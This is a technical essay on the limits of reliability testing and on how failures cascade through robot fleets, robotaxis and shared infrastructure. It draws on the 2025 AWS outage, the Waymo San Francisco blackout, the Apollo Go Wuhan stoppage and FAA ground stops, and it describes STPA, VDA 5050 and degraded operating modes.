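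A thousand robots working around the clock accumulate 3 million robot-hours in 125 days. If robots fail independently and none fails during the trial, that is enough to support a claim about the failure rate of individual robots. A single failure would extend the trial to about 198 days, because the upper limit on the failure rate would then be roughly 4.7/T, where T is the total robot-hours.

The same 125 days provide only 3,000 hours of evidence about failures that stop the whole fleet, such as a faulty map update or a crashed planner. Each hour counts only once, however many robots are running, because such a failure stops them all. If none occurs in that time, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is one per thousand hours, or about one every six weeks. Supporting a limit of one per million hours would take 342 years without such a failure.

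Software updates further reduce the evidence available for each version, because a new version may fail in new ways. If a new version is released every 30 days, each accumulates at most 720,000 robot-hours, which supports an upper limit of about four failures per million hours. The hours also have to include difficult conditions. If a hazard arises only during the busiest 1% of the time, only 30,000 of every 3 million robot-hours are relevant to it.

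Engineers also have to decide what counts as a failure. *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (Chen, Bastani and Tsao, 1995) defines reliability as the probability that a system plans and carries out a response before its deadline. By that definition, a correct plan that arrives late is a failure. The paper points out that planning software can fail in this way even when it has no bugs.

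### Claims too strong for any trial

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. For flight-critical parts of an airliner, the accepted limit is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. By the 3/T rule, supporting that figure would take 30 billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than three million years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still need over 300 years.

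Butler and Finelli also considered reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate of failures as programmers fix bugs. They concluded that these models still require excessive testing.

Another possible shortcut is to have separate teams write two versions of the software, with one backing up the other. If each fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, both fail on one in a million. But the same inputs may be hard for both. Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, and each version independently fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each still fails on one input in a thousand overall, but both fail on one in 10,000, which is a hundred times more often than if all failures were independent. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can't justify assuming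 independence at such extreme levels of reliability. A learned controller and its guard may also fail together if both use the same radar.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 with Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier beliefs with new evidence. If engineers start with no reason to prefer one failure rate over another, then after T hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is T/(T + t). A fleet that has run for 3,000 hours without a fleet-wide failure therefore has an even chance of lasting another 3,000, and only a 0.3% chance of lasting another million. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels of reliability that engineers can justify scientifically as relatively modest.

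According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very hard.

### Using evidence from before the trial

These arguments apply to testing alone, and engineers usually have other evidence, such as a proof about the path planner, records from other warehouses, or a design that limits what can go wrong. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend keeping the number of interacting parts small enough for accurate reliability analysis. A robot's safety scanner has few enough interacting parts that manufacturers can calculate its failure rate from data on its components, without waiting for a fleet to run for 3 million hours.

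Conservative Bayesian methods, which Littlewood, Strigini and others have developed, combine such knowledge with a trial. Engineers state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. For example, they might be 90% sure, from a proof and a design review, that the software contains no fault that could stop the whole fleet. For the other 10%, the method assumes a failure rate just above the limit b that they want to rule out, because such a fault is the hardest to notice. After T hours without a failure, their confidence that the rate is no higher than b is at least

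0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−bT)).

This reaches 95% when bT is about 0.75, so a claim of one failure per million hours needs about 750,000 hours of testing instead of 3 million. If the engineers were only 50% sure at the start, they would need 2.9 million hours, almost as many as with no earlier evidence.

Even 750,000 hours of testing would take 85 years for a whole fleet. After 125 days, the engineers could claim at most one fleet-wide failure per 4,000 hours, which is four times better than testing alone but far from one per million hours. The result also depends heavily on the initial 90%. If that figure comes from a proof that assumes no robot ever stalls, a failure-free trial on a quiet floor does little to justify it.

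### Starting with a small release

Staged release limits the harm that remaining uncertainty can cause. The operator starts with a few robots or junctions and expands if nothing goes wrong. Each step has to be cautious because, after T hours without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/T per hour, so a next stage k times as long could have roughly 3k failures.

Ten robots running for 30 days provide 7,200 robot-hours. If they have no failures and the operator then runs 30 robots for another 30 days, the first stage's results would still be consistent with about nine failures in the second. The operator therefore has to make early failures nearly harmless, for example by limiting speed and keeping people out. The open-loop trial on I-24 took this furthest, since drivers never saw the limits the controllers chose.

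A small fleet may also never encounter the situations that cause problems in a large one. Ten robots form 45 pairs that could get in each other's way, while 198 robots form 19,503. Ten robots spread across the whole floor will rarely meet. Confining them to a small fenced area would test them at the full fleet's density, but it wouldn't reproduce a jam that spreads across the building.

Operators can stage software updates the same way, installing each one at a single warehouse first. A bad update then stops one site instead of all. Twenty warehouses running the same version for 125 days also provide 60,000 site-hours, enough to support a limit of one site-wide failure per 20,000 hours. That calculation assumes the sites fail independently, which they don't if they share a cloud service. An outage there could stop all 20 at once. Operators will learn more by disabling the service in a controlled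 test than by waiting for it to fail.

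## How failures pass between linked systems

Twenty warehouses that share a cloud service can all stop when it fails, even if all their robots still work. City traffic has similar links. A robotaxi (a driverless taxi) may need a mobile network to reach the staff who help it, and the network needs electricity, so a failure in the network or the power supply can stop a robotaxi that has no fault itself.

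### What warehouses and traffic systems depend on

| Dependency | Use in a warehouse | Use in city traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Chargers, workstations, wireless network | Signals, detectors, mobile masts |
| Communication networks | Robots' orders and position reports | Route advice, robotaxis' requests for help |
| Positioning and time | Locating robots, synchronising clocks | Locating cars, keeping neighbouring signals in step |
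| Cloud services | Customer orders, stock records, scheduling | Travel-time estimates, maps, ride bookings |
| Shared software | One version on every robot | One version on every robotaxi |
| Remote staff | Restarting stalled robots | Advising robotaxis, changing signal plans |

These dependencies also rely on one another. Mobile masts often have batteries, but many last only a few hours, so a blackout at noon can cut communications by evening. Remote staff need power, a network and cloud software at the same time. If a list shows mobile networks and remote staff separately, readers can miss that one power cut may remove both.

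A machine may need a service for one function but not another. Without a network, many warehouse robots can still brake for an obstacle but can't receive a new order. Engineers therefore have to record which services each function needs, how long the function can continue without them, and what happens after that.

### Four routes of failure

A failure can spread when a service goes down, sends wrong data, or faces a surge in demand, or when one cause disables several backups. All four happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, on 19 and 20 October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the trouble began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on.

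Computers find DynamoDB by looking up its name in a directory of network addresses. Three copies of a program kept the directory up to date, each in a separate group of data centres so that a local fault couldn't stop them all. That night they interfered with each other:

1. One copy checked that its list of addresses was newer than the list in use, and then ran into long delays.
2. A second copy installed a much newer list.
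3. The delayed copy, relying on its earlier check, replaced the new list with its old one.
4. The second copy was clearing out old lists and deleted that one, which left the directory with no addresses for DynamoDB.

The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the three copies could update, so engineers had to repair the records by hand. Running three copies protects against a fire or power cut in one place, but not against a flaw in the program they all run. This was a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event disables many components at once.

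Backups of different makes can also fail from the same cause. Suppose a warehouse has two internet connections, and each is down for nine hours a year. If they failed independently, both would be down together for about half a minute a year. But if a single power cut causes one of those nine hours on both connections, the warehouse is offline for at least an hour that year, more than 100 times as long.

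Without addresses, neither customers nor other AWS services could open new connections to DynamoDB. An unreachable service is the easiest failure to detect because requests to it get no answer. The system that sent the request can then switch to a fallback.

Engineers restored the addresses by 02:25, after just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted until 14:20. A surge of demand caused part of the delay. The software that manages AWS's physical servers has to renew its registration of each one every few minutes, and it depends on DynamoDB to do so. By the time DynamoDB came back, a large number of registrations had lapsed. Renewing them all took so long that they expired again and went back into the queue before the software finished, so it made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers eventually limited new work and restarted some of the machines.

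Incorrect health check results prolonged the outage further. New servers went into service before their network settings had arrived, so automatic health checks failed on equipment that was working. Other software then took that equipment out of use, in some cases leaving too little capacity for the traffic. Engineers switched off these automatic removals at 09:36.

AWS's customer support site had a similar problem. It moved to another region as planned, and its designers had allowed for the account-data system not responding. But the system responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers. Wrong data can be worse than no data because it may not trigger the receiving system's fallback. A traffic signal controller could fail in the same way if a broken detector reported an empty road.

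### What the outage did to Amazon's warehouses

The outage affected Amazon's own warehouses, but there is little evidence about what happened inside them. GeekWire, a technology news site, collected posts from Reddit and X in which customers reported late deliveries. One warehouse worker described a full day of downtime, with ten hours on standby in case the system came back. AfroTech relays a CNBC report that warehouse and delivery staff couldn't reach internal tools. Soper (2021) reported delivery delays after an earlier AWS outage in December 2021.

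Ten hours is much longer than DynamoDB was unreachable, so the slow recovery probably affected the worker's site too. None of these accounts includes the number of sites that stopped, the software that failed or what the robots did. If the robots halted and waited, the warehouses lost a day's work without any added danger. To establish that, Amazon would have to publish the robots' movements and any near misses from the hours when the service failed and returned.

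### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, initially kept its service running. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer.

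In a blog post a few days later, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It blamed the stoppages on a spike in requests for confirmation, which created a backlog and delayed the replies. Stopped cars then added to the congestion. Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator. The city's side of the story is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also covers the fire, police and emergency departments. The two filings give this sequence:

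| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 | Signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts to recall cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and replies slow down |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a stopped Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
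| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | Reports to the city about stopped cars reach their peak |

The surge of requests doesn't explain everything, because the car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before the surge began. It is also unclear why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed. A Waymo director told city supervisors that the scale of the evening blackout had combined with the cars' caution at fully dark signals, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The sun set just before 17:00, so darkness may have made the junctions harder for the cars to judge, although Waymo hasn't said so.

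Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars were in the blackout area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car couldn't proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county transport authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that figure is the number of stops. It also reported that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. Dividing the stops by the 7,000 crossings wouldn't give a failure rate, because Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

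The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. SFMTA warns that its staff had little time to record such events, so the count of 42 is probably too low. It also warns that the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the blackout, so the count doesn't show how much of the gridlock Waymo caused.

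The role of the mobile network is disputed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that the blackout knocked out mobile networks, and that experts suspected this had cut the cars off from remote help. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* raised the same possibility, but also suggested that the cars may have rejected the advice they received or that Waymo may have managed its queue of requests badly. Neither of Waymo's accounts mentions lost connections. A spike in requests means many cars could still send them, which is evidence against a complete loss of contact. But some cars could have lost their connection while others overloaded the staff with requests.

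Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The distinction is not entirely clear, because a rule that makes each car request help can be sensible for 50 cars but overwhelm the staff when 800 follow it. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it first deployed its cars and was now adjusting them to its current scale.

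The regulator said within days that it was looking into the stoppages, according to Republic World's *California Examines Incidents of Stalled Waymo Robotaxis After San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). At a conference on 9 January, Waymo admitted its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a few cases but withheld the number of stops, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. Waymo released the number three weeks later. No official finding on the cause appears to have followed.

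### When requests outnumber staff

Waymo hasn't disclosed how many remote staff it had for each car, so this example uses invented numbers to show how such a backlog grows. If 100 requests arrive each minute and staff can answer 40, the queue grows by 60 a minute and reaches 600 cars after ten minutes. If staff answer in order of arrival, the last car in the queue waits 15 minutes (600 ÷ 40).

The delay continues after the surge ends. If requests then fall to 20 a minute, the queue shrinks by 20 a minute and takes another half hour to clear. Extra staff shorten the queue considerably, because it grows only by the number of requests that exceed answers each minute. With twice as many staff, only 200 cars would be waiting after ten minutes, and the last would wait two and a half minutes.

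This example assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, but a car waiting for help at a junction can't drive on and make another request. Suppose there are 800 cars, and each asks for help once every eight minutes of driving. At first they send 100 requests a minute. As cars stop, requests fall until they match the 40 a minute that staff can answer, which happens when 40 × 8 = 320 cars are driving. The queue then stops growing, but only because the other 480 cars are standing at junctions, where each waits 12 minutes.

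The order in which staff answer requests also matters. They should help a car in front of an ambulance first, but if they answer in order of arrival, it gets no priority. Smith noticed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. Answering a blocked car doesn't free it until the car in front moves. If a quarter of answers go to cars that are still blocked, staff who answer 40 requests a minute free only 30 cars.

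### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on main roads and elevated motorways in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 20:57. Early the next morning, police announced that nobody was hurt and that a preliminary investigation pointed to a system failure, but that they were still looking for the exact cause (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*).

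In the press, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a minimal-risk condition, the state a vehicle enters when it can't continue. In this case, the cars stopped where they were. Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, quotes Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, who also thought a communication failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software. One car played a recorded message citing a "network issue". Industry insiders quoted in HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* suggested instead that a safety self-check had stopped the cars. Both explanations could be true, since the check might have detected a lost connection.

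One passenger's experience suggests that the cars could still drive. His car stood on an elevated road for nearly two hours and then moved to the hard shoulder by itself. He told Wang that it moved only after the car's emergency call system finally responded. A car with broken driving software could hardly have done that, although one case is weak evidence about the other cars.

Neither Baidu nor the city has settled the question. A city transport official promised in April that the findings would be public. In early September, 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Apollo Go still hadn't disclosed the cause. By then the service had restarted in three districts, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

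The size of the failure is also uncertain. In a video cited by The Standard, a traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, while the July account by 凤凰网科技 gives 80 to 100. 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) puts Apollo Go's Wuhan fleet at about 400 cars, but Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, gives more than 1,000. A hundred cars would be a quarter of the smaller fleet and at most a tenth of the larger one. Either way, much of the fleet may have kept running or been off the road at the time. An official report would need to identify which cars stopped, because this could show what they had in common.

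Accounts of collisions are easier to reconcile. TechNode (2026) reports several rear-end collisions, and Wang mentions videos of cars hit from behind. Police said nobody was injured, which is consistent with both accounts.

Emergency contact worked for only some passengers. One reached customer service within seconds and got out of the car. The passenger on the elevated road kept getting cut off and eventually called the police. If the cars had lost their connection to Baidu, calls for help may have failed because they relied on the same connection, or there may have been too many callers for the staff to handle. The published accounts don't show which.

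### Why one safe stop differs from a hundred

When a single robotaxi stops in a traffic lane, other drivers can usually go around it. Suppose a road has three lanes that can each carry 1,800 cars an hour, and 3,600 cars an hour arrive. If one robotaxi blocks a lane, the other two have just enough room for the traffic. If a second robotaxi stops beside it, only one lane is left and a queue grows by 1,800 cars an hour. Drivers might take another street, unless a third robotaxi has stopped there.

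The stopped cars also share the same recovery crews, so each car waits longer on average when many stop at once. In another invented example, a company has ten crews, and each needs half an hour to remove a car. A car standing in a traffic lane has a 1% chance of being hit by another vehicle in each half hour. If one car stops, a crew removes it within half an hour, and the expected number of collisions is 0.01. If 100 cars stop at once, the crews remove ten every half hour. The last car waits five hours, and the average car waits 2.75 hours, or 5.5 half-hours. The expected number of collisions is then 100 × 5.5 × 0.01 = 5.5, which is 550 times as many as for one car.

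A safety case for one car would not cover this if it were based on the assumption that stops are rare and unrelated. A safety guard on the car can't correct that assumption because it has no information about the other 99 cars. Analysts quoted by TechNode suspected that the designers of Apollo Go's safe stop hadn't allowed for a large-scale failure.

Zhu argued that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. Smith has campaigned for a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal-risk condition. He thinks a car that stops in a live lane to wait for help, where a human driver wouldn't, may not deserve to be classed as able to drive without human backup. Both proposals, like a draft Chinese standard, would require the car to keep driving for a while without remote help. Doing so is risky if the fault is in the car rather than the network. Even if the cars can keep driving, 100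 of them on an elevated road may not all find somewhere to pull over.

### The interdependent-network model

In 2010 Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues published a mathematical model of how failures pass back and forth between two networks. Their main example was Italy's blackout of 2003, in which they described power stations and the communication network that controlled them as shutting each other down. In the model, each power node needs one particular communication node, and that communication node needs the same power node. A cascade runs as follows:

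1. Some power nodes fail at random.
2. Any power node cut off from the largest connected group that remains also fails.
3. Each communication node whose power node has failed stops working.
4. Any communication node cut off from the largest group in its own network fails too, along with its power node.
5. The second, third and fourth steps repeat until nothing more fails.

Suppose both networks are large, with links placed at random and an average of k links per node. If a fraction p of the power nodes survives the first step, the fraction P that still works at the end satisfies

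P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))².

The term in brackets is the chance that a node has a link to the working group. It is squared because a power node and its partner each need such a link in their own network. The equation for a single, independent network is the same without the square.

The square makes the paired networks collapse suddenly. With four links per node, losing 38% of a single network's nodes leaves about 55% working, and losing 39% leaves about 54%. In the paired networks, losing 38% leaves about 37% working, but losing 39% leaves almost none. An operator watching the paired networks decline would have little warning of the collapse.

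Real infrastructure breaks several of the model's assumptions. Few systems are linked one to one, and a mobile mast with a battery doesn't stop as soon as its substation does. Buldyrev's group showed that when fewer nodes depend on the other network, the sudden collapse becomes a gradual decline. Electricity also follows physical laws that the model ignores. A power line can fail from overload while it is still connected, and part of a grid can sometimes keep running after it is cut off from the rest. Investigators traced the Italian blackout to lines from Switzerland that failed under heavy load, which is not how failures start or spread in the model.

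Links between networks can also prevent failures. In 2017, Korkali and colleagues used a more realistic model of power flow and found that closer links between a grid and its communication network could make large blackouts less likely, because operators used the links to control the grid. Similarly, remote staff get robotaxis out of trouble on most days but become a bottleneck when too many cars need help at once.

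The model fits San Francisco particularly badly. According to Waymo, some of its cars stood at dark signals because staff were slow to answer their requests, and the model does not include queues, staff or time. The model gives engineers a reason to look for loops in which two systems depend on each other, but its 39% threshold cannot be applied to a particular city. To assess a city, they would need to measure how long each mast's battery lasts, how many requests the staff can answer, and what each car does when nobody replies.

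## Engineering and testing the links

A warehouse operator can find its weak links more easily than a city can, because it can switch off its own services on purpose. In a hypothetical warehouse with 200 robots, the planner runs in a cloud data centre and sends orders over the internet to an on-site computer, which relays them wirelessly to the robots. One company runs the warehouse, another built the robots, a third provides the cloud service, and a fourth employs the remote staff who restart stalled robots. When a robot breaks down, a technician has to walk into the aisle to repair it.

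### Finding hazards between companies

Each company can test its own part of a system and still miss a danger that arises between two parts. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how a car rental firm in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ships' motion set off the devices. The ferry system stopped until tow trucks had removed the cars, although nothing in the cars or ferries had failed.

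System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such hazards by studying commands and feedback as well as broken parts. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides it into four steps:

1. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In the warehouse, a robot moving in an aisle where someone is working is a hazard, and so is a row of robots standing in front of a fire exit.
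2. They draw the control structure, which shows who commands whom and what feedback comes back. The drawing has to include all four companies.
3. They work out how each command could be unsafe.
4. They look for the causes of each unsafe command.

The third step uses four standard types of fault. For the command "close aisle 7", which the planner gives before a technician goes in, they might produce this table:

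| Fault | Possible result |
|---|---|
| The command is missing | Robots keep entering while the technician is at work |
| The command is wrong for the situation | The closure traps loaded robots in front of a fire exit |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The technician enters before the last robot has left |
| The command ends too soon or continues too long | The aisle reopens with the technician inside, or stays closed until a queue of robots blocks an exit |

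For the fourth step, *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists causes such as late feedback, a controller's mistaken model of the process, and missing messages between controllers. The planner might count the aisle as empty because a robot's last position report got lost, or the remote staff might restart a stalled robot in aisle 7 without knowing that the planner has closed it. The second cause could be easy to overlook because the cloud company doesn't control restarts and the remote staff's employer doesn't control closures. The engineers respond by requiring that a gate keep the technician out until every robot has left the aisle, and that nobody be able to restart a robot in a closed aisle.

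Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. The claim needs independent confirmation because Leveson developed STPA and their handbook refers readers to presentations at workshops devoted to the method. STPA doesn't show how likely each cause is. If the engineers leave a company out of the drawing, they will probably miss the hazards it creates.

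### Specifying each message

The engineers next write a specification for every message that passes between companies. For the message that unlocks the gate to aisle 7, it could look like this:

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Meaning | No robot is in the aisle, and none has permission to enter |
| Units | Aisle number, and time of measurement in milliseconds |
| Valid range | Aisles 1 to 40, and no time in the future |
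| Maximum age | 1 second |
| Response time | An answer within 30 seconds of the request, or an alert to the supervisor |
| Behaviour on loss | The gate stays locked, and an aisle with a technician inside stays closed |

The meaning of "clear" needs the most care. If it meant only that the aisle was empty, a robot with permission to enter could do so a second later.

A range check catches some mistakes in units but not others. If one company sends speeds in millimetres per second and another reads them as metres per second, a robot moving at 2 m/s appears to be moving at 2,000 m/s, and the software can reject the message. But if the software reads a distance of 10 feet as 10 metres, the check misses the error because 10 metres is a normal distance.

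The requirement in the last row has to hold even if a computer restarts, so the on-site computer stores the closure itself, and only the technician can lift it. Each specification works as an assume-guarantee contract between two companies, so both have to agree to any change.

### What VDA 5050 covers and leaves open

The engineers can take some of the messages from VDA 5050, an existing format that lets one fleet-control system direct robots from different manufacturers. The German car industry association VDA developed the format with the engineering association VDMA, and companies can choose whether to use it. In April 2026, VDA (2026) announced version 3.0, the first to take account of robots that plan their own paths.

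VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) divides a robot's route into two parts. The robot may drive the first part, called the base, but not the second, called the horizon, which the planner can still change. If the robot loses its connection, it continues to the end of the base and stops. Wireless messages can get lost, so the planner can't change a base after sending it and must assume the robot has already driven it. The planner can try to cancel the order, but the specification treats cancellation as unreliable too.

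If a robot moving at 2 m/s has a 30 m base that runs through aisle 7, it may keep driving for 15 seconds after the planner decides to close the aisle, so the gate has to stay locked until every such robot has reported that it is out. Shorter bases reduce the wait, but a 6 m base lasts only three seconds, so even a brief network delay would make the robot brake.

VDA 5050 sends orders and position reports without confirming delivery. Numbered updates let a robot reject an old order and ignore a duplicate. Each update also has to start where the robot's current base ends, so the robot can detect that it has missed one. Robots report when something changes, such as passing a point on the route, and otherwise at least every 30 seconds. At 2 m/s, a robot could drive 60 m in that time. The warehouse has a one-second limit, so it needs more frequent reports.

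Some zones require permission to enter, and the planner can give that permission an expiry time. If a person takes over a robot and drives it by hand, the robot removes its zone requests from its reports, even if it is still inside such a zone. According to the specification, the planner can keep tracking the robot before letting others in. A planner that counted only permissions would treat the zone as empty, a hazard similar to the restart hazard that the engineers found with STPA.

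The VDA 5050 specification explicitly excludes safety requirements, methods for preventing or resolving deadlock, acceptance tests, cybersecurity and the division of responsibility between companies. *What is the VDA 5050?*, from the Karlsruhe institute (KIT) that leads its development, adds that robots must meet local safety standards separately. Two robots that comply with VDA 5050 can therefore still block each other in front of a fire exit.

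### From full service to an orderly stop

A degraded mode is a planned way of working with fewer services. The warehouse could have five modes, including full service:

| Mode | Starts when | What the robots do |
|---|---|---|
| Full service | All links work | Follow the cloud planner |
| Reduced service | The planner takes more than 1 second to reply | Drive at half speed and stay out of crowded aisles |
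| Local operation | The planner hasn't replied for 15 seconds | Finish their trips under simple zone rules from the on-site computer |
| Orderly stop | The planner has been away for 15 minutes, or the site loses mains power | Drive to parking bays away from the exits, one zone at a time |
| Stop on route | The on-site computer or the wireless network fails | Stop at the end of the base, which never lies in front of an exit |

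The times depend on the site. Suppose batteries keep the wireless network and the on-site computer running for 30 minutes, and ten robots a minute can reach their bays. Parking all 200 robots would then take 20 minutes. If they start as soon as the mains power fails, they finish with ten minutes to spare. If the operator waits 15 minutes to see whether the power returns, about 50 robots will still be on the floor when the network goes down.

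Local operation is dangerous if the cloud planner and the on-site computer both give orders. To prevent this, zone permissions from the cloud could expire after ten seconds. If clocks differ by at most a tenth of a second, all of these permissions will have expired by the time the on-site computer takes over after 15 seconds. The robot ignores a permission that arrives late because it has already expired. But a base, the part of a route already released to a robot, doesn't expire. The on-site computer therefore needs a copy of every base and must keep other robots off each one until the robot assigned to it reports that it has passed.

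The return to full service needs rules too. The cloud planner first has to receive the robots' current positions, bases and aisle closures. The engineers might also require five minutes of steady connection before the handover, so that a poor link doesn't make the fleet switch back and forth.

### Checking that backups are independent

The on-site computer is useful only if it survives whatever disabled the cloud service. To check this, engineers list the power supply, cable routes, network company, software version and data files that each system depends on. Anything on both lists could disable both systems. The engineers then switch off each shared item to see what happens.

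Two nominally separate cables can fail together. In September 2025, flights at Dallas's two main airports stopped for about five hours. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* quotes a letter in which an airline executive blamed two cut fibre-optic cables that carried the primary and secondary data paths. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, also blamed its contractor L3Harris for not making sure the backups worked.

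Separate cables don't help if both systems receive the same bad data. In January 2023, the FAA halted departures nationwide because of a damaged database file. An unnamed source in NBC Philadelphia's *Flight Disruptions Ease After FAA Outage* said the corrupted file had gone to both the main system and the backup. The warehouse has the same weakness if the on-site computer copies its map from the cloud every minute. The computer should keep an older map and check each new one before using it.

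Power can also be a hidden link between systems. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery that malfunctioned in 2013 and produced smoke. A system of fans and valves should have removed the smoke, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the fans and valves.

### Breaking the links on purpose

Engineers can try each failure in simulation first, then with a few robots in a fenced area, and finally with the whole fleet while nobody is on the floor. They would need at least five kinds of test:

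1. They cut a link, for example by unplugging the internet connection while robots are crossing aisle 7. The on-site computer should take over after 15 seconds, and no robot should stop in front of an exit. They repeat the test for the wireless network and the mains, and then for combinations.
2. They delay messages by half a second, then by one second and five, and deliver some out of order. If the delay keeps moving between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds, the fleet may switch repeatedly between full and reduced service.
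3. They corrupt data in ways that look normal, such as by shifting a robot's reported position by 3 m. Format checks won't detect this, so the test shows whether a second source, such as a sensor at the entrance to the aisle, does.
4. They overload the remote staff by making 50 robots ask for help at once. If two people each take two minutes per robot, the last robot waits 50 minutes. The staff should reach any robot near an exit first.
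5. They restore everything at once and check that the fleet recovers.

Recovery can fail even after every service is running again. Suppose all 200 robots request a new route and repeat the request every five seconds until they get an answer. Together they send 40 requests a second. If the planner can answer only 20, the backlog grows, and the planner wastes time on requests that robots have already repeated. If each robot doubles its wait after each attempt, the rate falls to 20 requests a second and then to 10, and the planner can catch up.

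Few results from such tests in warehouses are public, so real outages are better evidence of what the tests could find. In the October 2025 AWS outage, for example, a test that only cut a link would probably have missed the invalid data that disrupted AWS's support site, and one that ended as soon as DynamoDB came back would have missed the backlog of server registrations.

### Waymo's changes after the blackout

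The San Francisco blackout overloaded Waymo's remote staff while its cars were on public roads. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), Waymo responded with a fleet-wide software update that gives cars more information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". The company also said it would improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders.

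The update should reduce the number of requests, which is more useful than a small increase in staff. In the earlier example of 800 cars, the staff could only just keep up if each car requested help once every 20 minutes of driving instead of every eight.

But the change also creates new risks. A car that crosses without confirmation depends more on its own software. It also has to receive the information about the power cut, which may be impossible if the cut has disabled the mobile network. Waymo could test both risks by simulating a blackout in which some cars receive the information and others don't.

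Philip Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable". Two months before the blackout, the law professor Matthew Wansley and his co-authors had recommended that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies. Such an exercise could have revealed the staff shortage without blocking any streets, if it included hundreds of cars.

### Changing a system that already works

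A test result applies only to the versions that the engineers tested, so after each change they run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. New maps, settings and network equipment also count as changes.

The warehouse could then install the new version on ten of its 200 robots. Robots running the old and new versions have to work together during this stage, so the engineers also need to test that combination. They decide beforehand which results will make them stop the release, and they practise rolling back to the previous version. Rollback can fail if the new software has already converted the stock records to a format that the old software can't read.

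These precautions didn't prevent the nationwide ground stop of 13 November 2026, when the FAA halted departures for about four hours. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reported 5,000 cancelled flights and more than 10,000 delays by that evening. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a preliminary explanation, as FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports:

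1. On 21 October, an L3Harris technician tried to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, and failed.
2. He returned on 13 November. He didn't know that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself properly.
3. He forced the installation through.
4. The router sent a flood of messages over the backup copper line, and the flood spread across the network.

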